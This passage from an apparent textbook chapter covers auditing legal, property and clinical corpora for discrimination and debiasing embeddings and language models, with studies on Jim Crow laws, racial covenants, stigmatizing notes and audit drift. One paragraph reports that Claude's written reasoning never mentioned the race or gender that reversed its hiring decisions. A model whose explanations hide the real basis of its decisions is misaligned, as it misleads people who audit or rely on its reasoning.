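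Two thirds of the flagged documents are false hits, so the precision is only 33 percent. In a test set with 500 discriminatory documents and 500 others, the same detector would flag 495 of the discriminatory documents and 5 of the others, for a precision of 99 percent. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform on the whole corpus. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because only 0.5 percent of the corpus is discriminatory, so a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.5 percent of the time.

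An auditor who read 1,000 of the unflagged documents at random would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing even one of the 50 that the detector missed. It is more efficient to read documents that scored just below the detector's cutoff, or to run a second search that uses a different method and see what else it finds.

### Jim Crow laws in North Carolina

The *On the Books* project searched North Carolina's session laws from 1866 to 1967 for Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation and white supremacy. The team needed examples to train a model, according to UNC Libraries' *Project Overview*. The team drew on a book by the legal scholar Richard Paschal and on *States' Laws on Race and Color* (1951), a survey of every state by the lawyer Pauli Murray. The University of North Carolina, which now runs the project, rejected Murray in 1938 because of race.

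Experts labelled each training example as "Jim Crow" or "not Jim Crow", and the trained model classified the remaining laws. An attorney reviewed every law the model flagged and rejected 19 percent of them. Most of the rejected laws used words such as "race", "colored" or, most often, "white" in a non-racial sense. The final list has 1,939 laws. Library Journal's *UNC Libraries' Machine Learning Project Analyzes State's Jim Crow Laws* reported just over 900 at an earlier stage.

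The attorney reviewed only the laws the model had flagged, so the 19 percent measures how often the model was wrong when it flagged a law, not how many Jim Crow laws it missed. UNC Libraries consider the list probably incomplete because the model could recognise only explicit language, and a discriminatory law, such as a literacy test for voters, need not mention race. The list is therefore a reliable source of examples, but 1,939 probably understates the number of discriminatory laws the state passed.

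The project published the full text of the laws, the list of likely Jim Crow laws and its code. *On the Books* (Henley, Bruckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that universities in South Carolina and Virginia adapted the method. The Virginia team classified more than 730,000 sentences. It labelled 1,383 of them as training examples, using an "uncertain" category for those that needed another look. It also recorded whether any discrimination was overt or covert. Its best model was 93 percent accurate.

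The team found that explicit language peaked in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, while covert terms such as "qualified voter" became more common over time. It also found that implicit bias was easier to identify in individual sentences than in whole chapters. An expert reviewer may still need to read the surrounding law, because a sentence about qualified voters looks neutral unless the reader knows how the state decided who qualified.

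### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

A racial covenant is a clause in a property deed that bars people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court made these clauses unenforceable in 1948 and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but they remain in old deeds. In 2021 California ordered its counties to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of property records, which would take about 1.4 million hours to read at one minute per page.

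Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, worked with the county to search the 5.2 million pages of older records. They excluded deeds from before 1902, which were handwritten and defeated the available OCR software, and those from after 1980, which contain Social Security numbers. The team labelled 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and other US counties, of which 2,987 contained a racial covenant. They used 80 percent of the labelled pages to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a small open language model, and compared it with other methods on 739 of the remaining pages:

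| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.913 | 0.971 |
| Keyword search that allows misspellings | 0.992 | 0.898 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo without examples | 0.993 | 0.771 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with two examples | 0.926 | 0.961 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Keyword search looks respectable only because about seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in a thousand pages in the full collection. It wrongly flagged 28.9 percent of the test pages without a covenant, a rate that would produce about 1.5 million false hits across the collection.

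The fine-tuned model's perfect precision calls for the same caution because the test included only about 200 pages without a covenant. A model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of such pages would have a 13 percent chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them, but would produce about 52,000 false hits in the full collection.

When the team ran the model on all the records, it produced false hits, mainly in deeds from the 1960s and 1970s. Some of these deeds contained "fair housing" clauses that banned racial discrimination. The Santa Clara pages in the test set all dated from before the 1940s, so the test could not have revealed this problem. The team fixed most of it by discarding results with model confidence below 75 percent and any that contained the phrase "fair housing". They then checked a random sample of 200 remaining hits and found two errors. This puts precision on the real collection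 at about 99 percent (95 percent confidence interval 96.4 to 99.7), and is much stronger evidence than the original test.

The model's recall is less certain. The team chose the first 3,000 pages for labelling because they contained words such as "Negro" and "Mongolian", so the test mainly measured how well the model found covenants with explicit racial terms. The model might miss a covenant like one that Surani and colleagues cite, which barred residents who "would be injurious to the locality". In 1927 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld a reading of that covenant as excluding Black people.

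The model replaced only the manual search for covenants. County staff checked each passage it flagged, marked the unlawful words and sent the deed to the county's lawyers, who could approve the redaction, request corrections or reject it. The lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 covenants by the time the study appeared. The county records a redacted version of each deed and, as state law requires, keeps the originals, which form the basis of a historical registry. Running the model on the full collection cost $258, excluding labelling, OCR and legal review, compared with an estimated $1.4 million for manual review.

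The search found about 7,500 deeds with covenants, filed between 1907 and 1974. But counting documents greatly understates the effect, since one covenant in Palo Alto covered 196 homes. The team matched deeds to old survey maps and estimated that covenants applied to 24,522 lots, or about one in four homes in the county in 1950. Ten developers were responsible for roughly a third of the covenants. An auditor of court opinions has a similar problem, because a single opinion may have affected anything from one family to everyone in a state.

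### Stigmatizing language in clinical notes

Deeds with racial covenants often use similar wording, but stigmatizing language varies widely and depends on context. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could find such language in 3,643 hospital notes without further training. Two people had labelled the notes independently and a third had settled disagreements, with 1,783 notes marked as stigmatizing.

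The team ran two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters (weights) and one with 8 billion. They tried each with and without six labelled examples in the prompt, and at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. These are the results at the lowest temperature:

| Model and prompt | Stigmatizing notes found | Other notes correctly cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
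| 3 billion, no examples | 2.0% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| 3 billion, with examples | 28.9% | 94.2% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion, no examples | 15.2% | 98.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion, with examples | 94.1% | 47.4% | 70.2% |

Adding six examples to the larger model's prompt raised the share of stigmatizing notes the model found from 15 to 94 percent, but the model then wrongly flagged more than half of the other notes. Temperature mattered much less, changing accuracy by no more than three points. Human reviewers labeled 49 percent of the notes as stigmatizing. An auditor who used the first setting in the table would report 1 percent, and one who used the last would report 73 percent.

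The setting with the highest accuracy would be almost useless on ordinary records. Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing language in 2.5 percent of admission notes. At that rate, the setting would correctly flag about 2,350 of 100,000 notes and wrongly flag about 51,000. Many errors came from long notes in which neutral descriptions of serious illness looked like criticism of the patient. Both models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, which helps keep records private. Larger current models may well do better, but an auditor would still need to test the exact prompt on local notes.

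Fine-tuning works much better. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) studied language about addiction. They assembled 77,104 intensive care notes, half of them stigmatizing, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on some of them. The model correctly classified 97.2 percent of the notes it had not seen.

The team then tested the model on notes from the University of Wisconsin's hospitals. On a balanced sample of 4,144 notes, its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for stigmatizing and other notes, was 0.978. On all 288,130 notes, of which 0.72 percent were stigmatizing, it fell to 0.759. Even that average overstates how well the model identified stigmatizing notes. The other notes made up over 99 percent of the total, so their F1 score must have been close to 1, which means the score for stigmatizing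 notes was only about 0.5.

Some of the model's apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Sethi and colleagues had labelled the notes partly by searching for listed terms, a method that could miss unusual wording. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 notes that the fine-tuned model had flagged but the labels had not, and agreed with the model on 10 of them. The specialist also agreed on 22 of 186 such notes flagged by a version of the model that relied on written guidelines instead of fine-tuning. Experts should therefore review disagreements between a model and the labels before these are counted as the model's errors.

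The labels also reflect present-day standards. One of the most common terms, "alcohol abuse", was an official psychiatric diagnosis in the United States until 2013. Current guidance discourages the term, but its frequent use in notes from before 2013 is weak evidence that the doctors were hostile to their patients.

### Tracing a bias to particular documents

An auditor can also start from a measured bias and look for the documents behind it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define a document's contribution as the change in bias that would result from leaving it out:

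$$\Delta_p B=B(w)-B(\tilde{w})$$

Here *B* is a measure of bias such as the WEAT effect size, *w* is the embedding trained on the whole corpus, and *w̃* is the one trained without document *p*. A positive result means the document increases the bias. Calculating this directly would require training a new embedding for every document, which is impractical for a corpus as large as the team's 1.4 million New York Times articles.

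Brunet and colleagues found a shortcut for GloVe. GloVe learns from a table that counts how often words occur near each other, and this table is simply the sum of the counts from each document. Subtracting one document's counts therefore gives the exact table for the corpus without it. The method then estimates how far the embedding of each word *i* would move:

$$\tilde{w}_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde{X}_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\right]$$

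*X* and *X̃* are the word's counts before and after the subtraction, and *L* measures how badly its embedding fits them. The bracket gives the change in the slope of that error, which shows which way the embedding should move. *H* measures how sharply the error curves, which determines how far. *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. The rest of the model stays fixed. Because WEAT uses only a few dozen words, the calculation can skip all the others in the document.

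To test the estimates, the team removed groups of documents and trained new embeddings. The estimated and actual changes agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985. The team could not test single documents because their effects are smaller than the random differences between training runs.

In the New York Times articles, the effect size for the association of science with men and arts with women was 1.14. Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07 percent of the corpus, reversed the association. The articles that most increased the bias included obituaries of male astronomers, while those that most reduced it included one about the obstacles women face in astronomy. Some influential articles contained only words related to the test's science and arts words, not the words themselves, so a keyword search would have missed them.

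The result exposes a weakness in WEAT, so it does not show that a few articles caused most of the bias. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can easily shift the embedding of a rare word. Someone could therefore get a good score by removing a handful of documents while leaving almost all the text about women unchanged. The method is a good way to choose which documents to read first, but it does not establish that those documents are unjust.

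Tracing a language model's output to its training text is harder. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for exact matches to passages in a model's answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and the tool performed poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens. Paraphrased legal or medical text would probably cause the same problem. Even an exact match shows only that the words appear in the training text, not that they caused the answer.

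Other methods try to estimate which training documents caused a particular answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces stereotypes and other undesirable answers to training documents and to phrases within them. It uses the model's internal representations of text because the effect of one document on billions of weights is too small to measure well. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model towards and then away from a particular answer, and looks for training documents that one adjusted version predicts better than the other. Its results agreed well with those from models retrained from scratch.

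Different attribution methods can point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim, so an auditor should choose the methods in advance and report the results of all of them. These methods also require access to the training text, which most commercial developers do not publish.

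### Recording the result

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they checked it for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Díaz and colleagues suggest recording each analysis with its purpose, the word lists or classifiers used, the result and any action taken. The record of a search for discriminatory content should also include the definition used, the cutoff for flagging a document, and the proportion of such content in the test set.

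The record should also include reviewers' decisions, even on documents they rejected or could not agree on. Santa Clara County's discarded "fair housing" clauses, for example, are useful to another county that wants to use the same model. The record should also list documents nobody searched, such as the county's handwritten deeds, so that later readers do not assume they were checked and found clean.

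## Removing, marking or rebalancing biased material

After a source audit finds discriminatory documents, developers can change the documents, the embeddings computed from them, or the finished model. If deleting documents leaves a model with no training text about segregation laws, it may be unable to explain why a court struck one down or to identify a new rule that resembles one. Keeping the documents risks teaching the model to imitate them.

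### Deleting documents

Developers often delete text with automatic filters. The creators of C4, a widely used web corpus, dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a sample of 100,000 deleted pages and found that only 31 percent were mainly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics, including some legislative discussions of same-sex marriage.

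The word list removed 42 percent of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32 percent of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those it labelled as white-aligned English. The classifier is unreliable, though. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to read C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled as African American English. Even among pages labelled with at least 90 percent confidence, the speakers found features of the language in only 23 percent. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so the 42 percent may partly reflect the removal of pages about hip-hop.

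Other filters show the same pattern. Deas and colleagues tested 16 and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans, especially in comparisons using social media posts and song lyrics.

Keeping every text can also cause harm. The three speakers' ratings suggest that more than a quarter of the African American texts in C4 are unsuitable for a model to generate and may reinforce stereotypes. But the speakers hardly agreed on which texts these were, so a developer could not simply ask reviewers to find and delete them.

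Word filters are even less suitable for legal text, where judges quote offensive language to condemn it. Removing opinions written before a certain date requires no judgment about their wording, but the biased associations persist in recent opinions, as the experiment with American case law showed.

### Adding and rebalancing examples

Developers can also add text to weaken an association. In counterfactual data augmentation, software copies a sentence and swaps the group terms, so that the training data contains both "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift". This weakens the link between nurses and women in the data. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) applies the method to news commentary and five language models, the largest of which, Llama-3.2-1B, has about a billion parameters. Success at that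 scale would be weak evidence that the method works for a far larger model trained on millions of court opinions.

Swapping also works badly on text that records facts. In *Bradwell v. Illinois* (1873), the US Supreme Court allowed Illinois to refuse a woman a licence to practise law. In a swapped copy, the rejected applicant would be a man, which is false and would hide the discrimination.

The technique makes more sense for examples that teach a model to decide. A developer could train triage software on the same emergency case twice, changing only the patient's race and keeping the same correct answer. But someone still has to choose that answer. If the hospital gave a Black patient too little pain relief, copying its decision to an otherwise identical case with a white patient teaches the model to undertreat both. Swapping "Black" and "white" also doesn't remove the indirect clues in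 nursing notes that Adam and colleagues' model could use to infer race.

Rebalancing existing examples has a similar weakness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites work in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups had equal success rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a gap of about 10 percent.

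### Keeping the text and marking its status

Labeling a document, for example as "overruled" or "replaced in 2021", preserves it while warning its users. The Bluebook's labels for slavery citations work this way, though writers have to add them one citation at a time.

In training, a label is just more text, and it can help only if the model learns to connect it with the passage it describes. The model may not make that connection if the warning is on the first page of a long opinion, far from the biased paragraph. Retrieval software can instead store the label as a separate field and use it to exclude or flag a document before the model receives it, which works whether or not the model has learned what the label means.

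### Removing a direction from an embedding

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a repair for word embeddings that needs no change to the documents. It finds a gender direction **g** from pairs such as "he" and "she", then subtracts from each neutral word **w** the part that lies along that direction. If **w** and **g** both have a length of one, the new embedding is:

$$\mathbf{w}'=\frac{\mathbf{w}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}\rVert}$$

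Suppose the direction from men to women is (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (1, 0). Their dot product, the word's projection, is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so "nurse" leans towards women. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.36, 0.48), from "nurse" leaves (0.64, −0.48). Dividing this by its length, 0.8, gives (0.8, −0.6). The dot product with the gender direction is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The full method, called hard debiasing, does not alter words such as "mother" that have a gender by definition. It also adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that each neutral word is equally close to both.

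Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022), in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, applied hard debiasing to legal embeddings. They began with Law2Vec, a public embedding built mostly from legislation, with some US Supreme Court decisions. They also trained their own on 327,248 legal documents from the UK, the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan, leaving out the Supreme Court decisions. To measure bias, they compiled 57 crime-related words and projected each onto the gender direction.

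In Law2Vec, every crime word except "complication" leaned towards men, most strongly "burglary" at −0.23. In the new embedding, some leaned towards men and others towards women, from −0.15 for "disregard" to 0.16 for "escape". The team suspects that the Supreme Court decisions explain the difference, because they describe real crimes in which many of the people involved were men. Other differences between the two corpora could also have contributed.

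Sevim and colleagues conclude that all the legal embeddings contain unacceptable gender bias, but the evidence of bias in their own is weak. If 57 words pointed in random directions in an embedding with 300 numbers per word, the most extreme projection would be about 0.15, and the spread they found is not much wider than that. Law2Vec's one-sided pattern is harder to explain by chance, although crime words resemble one another and so tend to fall on the same side.

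After debiasing, the projections shrank to about 0.00000003. The formula guarantees a result of zero apart from rounding, so this shows only that the software did the subtraction correctly. The method failed on the separate Japanese embedding because its corpus was too small to contain most of the gender pairs.

The more informative test checked whether the embeddings were still useful after gender was removed. The team used them to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation in cases under nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. For eight of the articles, accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points, and it often rose. The largest fall, from 79.55 to 72.72 percent with the Canadian embedding, came under Article 14, which prohibits discrimination. That test had only 44 cases, so the fall amounts to three more wrong predictions.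 This is weak evidence that removing gender does the most damage in discrimination cases, though such an effect would be plausible.

Debiasing therefore did little harm to these predictions. The team did not test whether it made them fairer to women or men.

### Words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that such methods mostly hide bias. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from an embedding, leaving out words like "mother", and asked a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without telling it about gender. They then repeated the test on debiased embeddings. Sevim and colleagues later did the same with legal text. The table shows how often the clusters matched the words' original gender lean, where guessing would give about 50 percent:

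| Embedding | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| GloVe, with gender confined to one number | 100% | 85.6% |
| Law2Vec | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Combined legal corpus | 100% | 99.8% |
| UK law | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| EU law | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Canadian law | 100% | 100% |
| Australian law | 99.9% | 97.1% |

A small calculation shows why the clusters remain. Suppose each word is a vector of three numbers, the first representing gender, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Their cosine similarity is 0.87. Setting the first number to zero and rescaling gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), with a cosine similarity of 0.80. Neither vector now has a gender component, but the two are still close because the words shared more than gender.

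A classifier can exploit the gender associations that remain after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg trained one on 1,000 words from the debiased Google News embedding, and it correctly identified whether words had originally leaned male or female for 88.9 percent of another 4,000. Software that screens job applications could likewise learn to prefer words stereotypically associated with one gender without using "he" or "she".

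These clusters partly reflect subject matter rather than prejudice. The most female-leaning words included "breastfeeding" and "sew", and an embedding that didn't group words by subject would be useless. The experiment shows that gender can still be recovered, so any claim to have removed it is false, but it doesn't show that a particular application will use that information.

Later researchers tried to remove traces of a group more thoroughly, an approach called concept erasure. One method trains a classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats the process. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) instead sets an eraser against a classifier that tries to recover gender.

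*LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when erasure succeeds against linear classifiers, which score an embedding by multiplying its numbers by fixed weights and adding them up. No such classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every group } i$$

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average embedding, so if all groups have the same average embedding, the classifier can't use the embeddings to predict a person's group. The LEACE method makes these averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

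The method's developers tested it on short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap in recall between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. A company that erases gender once and then retrains its classifier may therefore lose much of the benefit.

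The guarantee also does not cover Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, which was nonlinear. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports removing gender almost completely from GloVe embeddings, even against nonlinear methods of recovering it. Keeping fewer dimensions makes gender harder to recover but can also discard useful meaning.

### Instructions and edits inside the model

The simplest way to correct a trained language model is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on models screening job applicants, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With bare résumés, racial and gender gaps in interview rates almost disappeared. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent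 of applicants, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the instructions.

The gaps favoured Black and female candidates, so they did not simply reproduce past discrimination in hiring. They persisted after the researchers removed phrases about diversity from the company description. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases where changing a candidate's race or gender reversed Claude's decision, its written reasoning never mentioned either characteristic.

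Other recent tests also found instructions weak:

- *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) told a model that writes stories about images not to judge people by race, gender or appearance. Its gender bias score fell only from 27.32 to 25.22.
- *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found two changes to the prompt ineffective in a hiring task. Most models rated women as more hirable than men but recommended paying them less, so a correction that simply favoured women would have fixed one error and worsened the other.
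- *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) asked three larger models to answer again without bias. Bias scores did not fall consistently with model size.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They found directions for race and gender, then changed each activation **v** as follows:

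$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}-b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here **u** is the direction for race or gender, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If one group's activations averaged 3 along the direction and the other's averaged 5, the edit would set all of them to 4. Hard debiasing would set them to zero, and in early trials this left some models unable to give valid answers.

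The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers had found the race direction using explicit signals such as names, but the edit also reduced bias triggered by membership of a historically Black college's alumni network.

The two findings are compatible because Gonen and Goldberg asked whether gender was recoverable, while Karvonen and Marks asked whether it changed a decision, and a decision can stop depending on information that the model still contains. Their edit requires access to the model's weights, and Karvonen and Marks tested it only on hiring, with two racial groups and two genders. It would be a bad choice for software that assesses discrimination claims, where a person's race may be the central fact.

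Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its decisions, for example by approving loans above a score of 0.60 for one group and 0.55 for another. Narla tested such thresholds on models that use tables of data rather than text. The thresholds reduced the gap between groups in 9 of 14 cases where it was large, but increased it in 3 of 4 where it was small. In the five large-gap cases where they failed, the thresholds did reduce the gap after the analysis excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on separate data. Such thresholds also bring back explicit adjustments by group, which kidney specialists have just removed from their formula.

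### What to delete and what to keep

Whether to delete or keep a discriminatory text depends on whether a model can learn from it without adopting its view. GPT-4's race-adjusted kidney estimates suggest that it may not. The chatbots that Omiye and colleagues tested rejected the notorious myth about race and brain size, but obscure errors are more dangerous, and a deletion campaign would most likely miss them.

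For pretraining, it is usually better to keep unjust laws and outdated guidance, mark them, and include the documents that overturned or replaced them. Deleting them would leave the model less able to recognise discrimination, and any rules that later documents repeat without their history would remain in the data. It makes sense to remove duplicates, such as sentences pasted from one clinical note to the next, because no knowledge is lost.

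Fine-tuning examples need stricter selection because the model learns to produce the answers they contain. A developer should not use a biased treatment decision as a correct answer, but could show the model the old decision with an explanation of what was wrong with it. Swapped cases are most useful at this stage, if someone has checked the answer for both patients.

When a retrieval system answers a question about current law or care, the safest default is to search only documents in force. Superseded documents can stay in a separate archive for historical questions, much as Santa Clara County redacts its deeds but preserves the originals in a registry. A Thai lawyer asking about a death in 2014 could then still find the statute that applied. Mistaken removals are also easier to reverse in a retrieval system than in a trained model.

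Removing the gender direction from a search tool's embeddings is riskier, because someone looking for cases on pregnancy discrimination needs the tool to treat gender as relevant. Removing biased material from a document store also doesn't erase what the model learned in training. A hospital that removes the old race-adjusted kidney formula from its store should still ask the model for estimates for otherwise identical Black and white patients, and check that they match.

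## How an audit goes out of date when data or models change

An audit result applies only to the model, data and tests used at the time. If a hospital finds that a model's kidney estimates match for Black and white patients, that result covers one model, one store of documents and one set of questions on one day. Similarly, a WEAT effect size of 0.88 describes one embedding, trained on one corpus and tested with one choice of word lists. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls the period during which a result still describes the system the result's "temporal validity". The audit report does not change when that period ends, so a reader can easily rely on it for too long.

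### Documents that arrive, leave or get rescanned

Legal collections grow unevenly. RECAP, a free archive of US federal court filings, grows as a browser extension uploads copies of the documents its users open. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, note that these users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, so the archive has too few filings by people who represent themselves. If a legal aid charity installed the extension on its computers, many such filings could arrive at once. An association measured in the archive might then change even though nobody had started writing differently.

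The people filing cases are changing too. Excluding prisoners' cases, self-represented people brought about 11 percent of federal civil cases for two decades, but 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025.

Digitisation can change an audit's result even when no one has written a new document. As Howard University puts more of its Black newspapers online, an older audit of "what is online" describes a smaller and whiter collection than the current one. Better scanning also changes the results for documents an auditor has already searched, because searches start to find words that the old software misread.

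Deleting data can also make an audit out of date. A hospital that destroys records after a fixed number of years steadily loses its oldest notes and the wording of that period. Brunet and colleagues' experiment with New York Times articles showed that even a small loss can affect a result.

### A new embedding model behind a search tool

When a developer replaces the embedding model in a retrieval system, the list of numbers stored for each document changes, even if the document is the same. Similarity scores from the two models are not on the same scale. Suppose the old model gave relevant passages a cosine of about 0.6 and irrelevant ones 0.3, and the software passed on everything above 0.5. If the new model gives them 0.85 and 0.75, the same cutoff lets the irrelevant passages through too.

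If a developer uses a new embedding model only for new court opinions, and the old and new models produce lists of numbers of the same length, the search software will compare unrelated numbers without reporting an error. Older opinions would then appear in search results almost at random. Even if the developer reprocesses every opinion with the new model, it may rank documents about one group differently, so an auditor has to check again which documents the tool returns.

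### Eleven years of surgery

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines "fairness drift", a term clinical researchers use, as a change in a model's performance that differs between groups. Few clinical researchers have measured it. *KAISEN* (2026) observes that most audit research evaluates a model at a single point in time.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained separate models on the 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever its predicted risks stopped matching patients' outcomes. The death model was updated twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

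Every three months they compared the models' performance for Black and white patients and for women and men. The table gives some of the results:

| Model and gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy for women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Death, accuracy for women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy for women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
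| Pneumonia, accuracy for Black and white patients | Widened | Both groups gained, but the gap remained |
| Pneumonia, match between predicted and actual risk for women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, so it ended up larger than without updates |

The gap in the last row narrowed because the unchanged model's predictions got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the narrowing did not improve anyone's care. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) warn about this and recommend reporting each group's results alongside the gap. The updates then helped men more, probably because men had 91 percent of the operations and the updates aimed at accuracy for patients as a whole.

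Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the models used structured data such as diagnoses rather than the text of notes. But the central finding is hard to dismiss because the unchanged copies of the models were identical in 2014 and 2023. Their gaps can only have changed because patients, hospitals or records changed.

An audit can go out of date when a disease becomes more common in one group, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10 percent of those without it, in both of two groups. If 10 percent of each group is ill, 1,000 people from either group produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47 percent of alarms are correct. If the disease then becomes twice as common in one group and nothing else changes, 1,000 people from that group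 produce 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 67 percent are correct. An audit that found equal recall (the share of cases detected) would still be valid, but one that found alarms equally reliable in both groups would not. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that this kind of change preserves some fairness measures but can change others.

Change can also be abrupt. Davis and colleagues recount that a sepsis model's alerts rose by 43 percent early in the coronavirus pandemic, which led to the model's temporary shutdown.

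A new version of a model doesn't always cause problems, though. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* repeated the fairness audit after a vendor updated its product. The model's performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major sign of a separate disadvantage by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

### Testing the same investor a year later

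Davis and colleagues could keep an old model because they had built it, but an organisation that rents a language model from a provider usually can't keep an old version. Facchini tested how this affects an audit by having models from five providers act as a venture capitalist. Each prompt named a founder and described their young company, which originally sold a language-learning tool. The model decided whether to invest and how many euros.

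Only the founder changed within each test. Facchini used 36 names to signal gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). Each founder had studied at a prestigious university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same three countries (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). These combinations produced 216 founders, and each test presented every founder to the model 25 times. The tests took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 and made 248,400 calls in total.

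Of the four models from 2025, only a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later by the same name and route. The prompts were identical to the last character. The effect sizes below are differences in the average investment, divided by the standard deviation:

| GPT-4.1's preference | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
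| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros. As a group, the nine preferences Facchini measured changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant under the strictest test, which treats the 36 names rather than the thousands of calls as the sample. So there is good evidence that the model's pattern of preferences changed, but much weaker evidence about which ones did. The 2025 records also don't show which model answered, so OpenAI may have changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name.

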